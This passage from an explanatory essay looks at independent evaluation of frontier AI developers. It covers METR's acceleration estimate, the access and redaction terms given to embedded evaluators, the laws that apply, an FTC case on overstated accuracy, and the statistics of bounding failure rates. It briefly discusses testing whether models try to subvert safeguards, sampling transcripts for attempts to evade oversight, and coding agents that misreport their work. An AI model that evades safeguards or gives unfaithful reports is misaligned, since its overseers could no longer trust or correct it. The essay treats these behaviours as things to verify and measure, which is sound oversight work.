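METR published that review on the same day as its assessment that found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. It had the same access for both, which was far better than what the October reviewers had. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

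The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

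METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research could therefore be true even if people still do the most important work.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted evidence that it said could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

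Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable, but the redactions make the assessment weaker evidence. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that outsiders can't tell a competent investigation from a friendly one if evaluators publish only a verdict, but that other scientists can judge the evaluators if they also publish the evidence. By that standard, the acceleration estimate is an informed opinion from people with unusual access, and outsiders can only partly check it.

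### Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluators

Since the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ a good deal:

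| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company equipment and internal tools | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive findings | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
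| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | Refused requests, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | Questions it couldn't assess, and the effect of redactions |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications under the new arrangement, although it could have vetoed the October review. Anthropic can still demand redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

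OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable model it examines, but it can't publish those results. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints to that committee.

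Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but the logs don't show it and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo has to leave it out of the report. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

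Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI agreed to voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of the pledge its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. METR's part is broader than Transluce's. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's part is harder to call an independent assessment because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

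Payment is less of a concern in AI evaluation than it was under Gujarat's old audit system. METR took no payment for the acceleration assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing, equipment and desks. But AI companies still choose their evaluators, whereas Gujarat's reformed system assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool.

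That choice lets a developer punish an unwelcome result by ending the access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR can't be one, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself discloses. Gyges points out that conflict-of-interest rules would bar an accountant with such ties from an audit. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

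METR's record is the best reply to Gyges, who was writing in September. Over the next two months, METR called Anthropic's safety evidence far from adequate, disputed whether the company's models had crossed a threshold, and drew attention to the company's redactions. METR also disclosed that a member of the acceleration team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the work. This is evidence of candour, though outsiders cannot know which criticisms an evaluator decided not to make.

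Another safeguard is for one evaluator to assess several companies by the same method, since a company that refused to take part would stand out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

### What the law requires

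Developers agreed to all of these arrangements voluntarily. Recent laws require much less access, but a developer can't opt out of them:

| Law | Main duty on large developers | Who examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | State officials receive the incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | State officials receive the incident reports |
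| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo an audit every year, starting in 2028 | An independent auditor |
| The EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Submit to an evaluation if the European Commission orders one | The Commission or experts it appoints |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the New York and California rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audit requirement. A published framework is a company's promise about how it will manage risk and doesn't show that the company keeps it. An incident report depends on the company noticing the incident and classifying it as serious.

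SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception covers much honest optimism about risk, a limit the False Claims Act shares.

The EU's power is the closest to an assigned auditor, since the Commission decides when to evaluate a model and who does it. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its evaluations are discretionary, while Illinois's audits will be annual.

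All four laws mainly address danger, and none requires a developer to prove that its agent handles refunds as well as advertised. In the United States, policing such claims falls mostly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's *FTC Order Requires Workado to Back Up Artificial Intelligence Detection Claims* (2025), independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text, 45 percentage points lower. Guessing would score 50 percent on a test in which people wrote half the texts. The FTC alleged that the developers had trained the underlying model to work on academic writing, so Workado had treated evidence from one use as evidence for another. The settlement bars Workado from making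 such accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

The FTC rightly requires sellers to have evidence for a claim before they advertise it. But it reviews claims only after customers have seen them, and it can pursue only a few. It also needs a claim specific enough to test, such as "98 percent accurate". A claim like "works like your best employee" is probably too vague.

### A claim that held

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a proof by its AI about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. The AI's proof shows that the pure form of the theory, without matter particles, exists in four dimensions. A computer checked the proof, and in November a committee of five outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills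 Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The result is half of a famous prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

Even after the computer check, the committee had to judge whether the formal definitions describe the theory that physicists care about, which only people who know the field can do. The experts also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker would not have caught this, because credit has no bearing on whether a theorem is true. The omission matters to anyone using the result to measure what the AI can do unaided, because some of the difficult steps were already in the literature.

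For most work that companies want from agents, nobody can define success precisely enough for a program to check it. When a customer asks for a refund on a cracked table, a program can confirm that the shop paid the right customer, paid only once, and paid no more than the table's price. But deciding whether the customer deserved the refund takes judgement, because the crack may have been there for a month. A business plan or a research agenda is even harder to check, because its quality may become clear only years later and depends on events the agent didn't control.

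Safety claims have a similar problem. Cotra argues that companies' current claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants investigators to concentrate on producing evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes to organise evaluations around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. The two approaches are compatible if developers make their claims more precise. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use, among others. A single transcript showing such an attempt could refute this claim. Checking a random sample of transcripts and finding only harmless ones would not prove it, but would put an upper bound on how often such attempts are likely to occur.

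### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the furniture shop's agent has handled *n* refunds without a mistake. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a somewhat unreliable agent can be lucky. If it fails with probability *f* on each refund, and one refund doesn't affect the next, the chance of a clean record is (1 − f)^n. To find the 95 percent upper bound on *f*, set that chance to 5 percent:

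(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so:

f ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean refunds, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the agent fails less than about once in 100. An agent that failed more often would have produced such a record less than one time in twenty. A single failure raises the number of runs considerably:

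| Claim: success rate of at least | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

The last row corresponds to the rate of severe errors that Pieces Technologies advertised to Texas hospitals. To support that rate by testing alone, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Many benchmarks are far too small to support even the claim in the third row. A perfect score on all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index would support a claimed success rate of only about 98.8 percent.

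The test is hard for suppliers to pass. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 refunds has only a 5 percent chance of completing 2,995 of them without a mistake, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance. A supplier that wants to prove its agent handles 99.9 percent of refunds correctly therefore needs either an agent that is much more reliable than that or a larger test that allows some failures.

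The formula also assumes several things that a supplier can get wrong, starting with independence. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 sample refunds repeated 100 times each, the supplier has learned little about other refunds. If none of the 30 involved a gift card, repeating them won't reveal that an agent fails on every gift-card refund. The bound on the share of refund types that the agent can't handle is therefore about 10 percent, because *n* is 30 rather than 3,000.

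The supplier also has to fix the number of runs beforehand and report the result, whatever it is. If it can discard failed tests and take up to ten in total, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99.9 percent has a 40 percent chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure in one of them, instead of the 5 percent chance it has in a single test. But a new version of the agent does need a new test, because the old runs came from a different product.

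Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If the checker catches only a fraction *d* of them, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). GPT-6 Astra, without guidance, caught 60 percent of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports. A checker that did as well on refunds would have to find no failures in 5,000 runs, where a perfect checker needs 3,000.

The same arithmetic limits what evaluators can conclude from logs. If they read 3,000 random transcripts of a model's internal use and find no attempt to evade safeguards, they can be fairly confident that fewer than one transcript in 1,000 contains an attempt they would have recognised. If the company produces a million transcripts a month, up to 1,000 of them could still contain one. Random sampling is therefore too weak to rule out a failure that would be catastrophic even once. Evaluators need other evidence, such as tests designed to provoke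 the behaviour or a demonstration that the safeguards would stop it.

### One claim, rewritten

The furniture shop's supplier might advertise that its "fully autonomous agent resolves refunds with 99.9% reliability". Nobody could prove that wrong, because it doesn't define "resolves" or give the conditions. A version that someone could test might read:

> Version 3.2 of our agent handled 3,000 refund requests, drawn at random from all those the shop received between March and May. It could pay up to €200 without approval, and neither the shop's staff nor ours stepped in before payment. An accounting firm that the shop chose, and that we could not dismiss, compared every decision with the shop's written refund policy. It found two errors, both overpayments on gift-card orders.

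The agent got 99.93 percent of these refunds right, but the test is too small to justify the original figure. With two failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6.3 ÷ n, or 0.21 percent for n = 3,000, so the test supports a claim of 99.7 percent but not yet 99.9. The supplier could fairly advertise the raw result of two errors in 3,000 and let buyers calculate the bound themselves.

A sceptic can also check each detail. The shop can count its own requests to see whether 3,000 is a fair sample, look in the supplier's logs for hidden staff, and ask the accountants for the two errors. Since both errors involved gift cards, the shop can send gift card orders to a person and leave the others to the agent.

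Checking 3,000 refunds at two minutes each would take an accountant 100 hours, and a small shop may not need to check that many. To show that the agent beats the shop's break-even rate of 95.2 percent, it is enough to check 62 refunds and find no mistakes, or to check about 100 and find only one.
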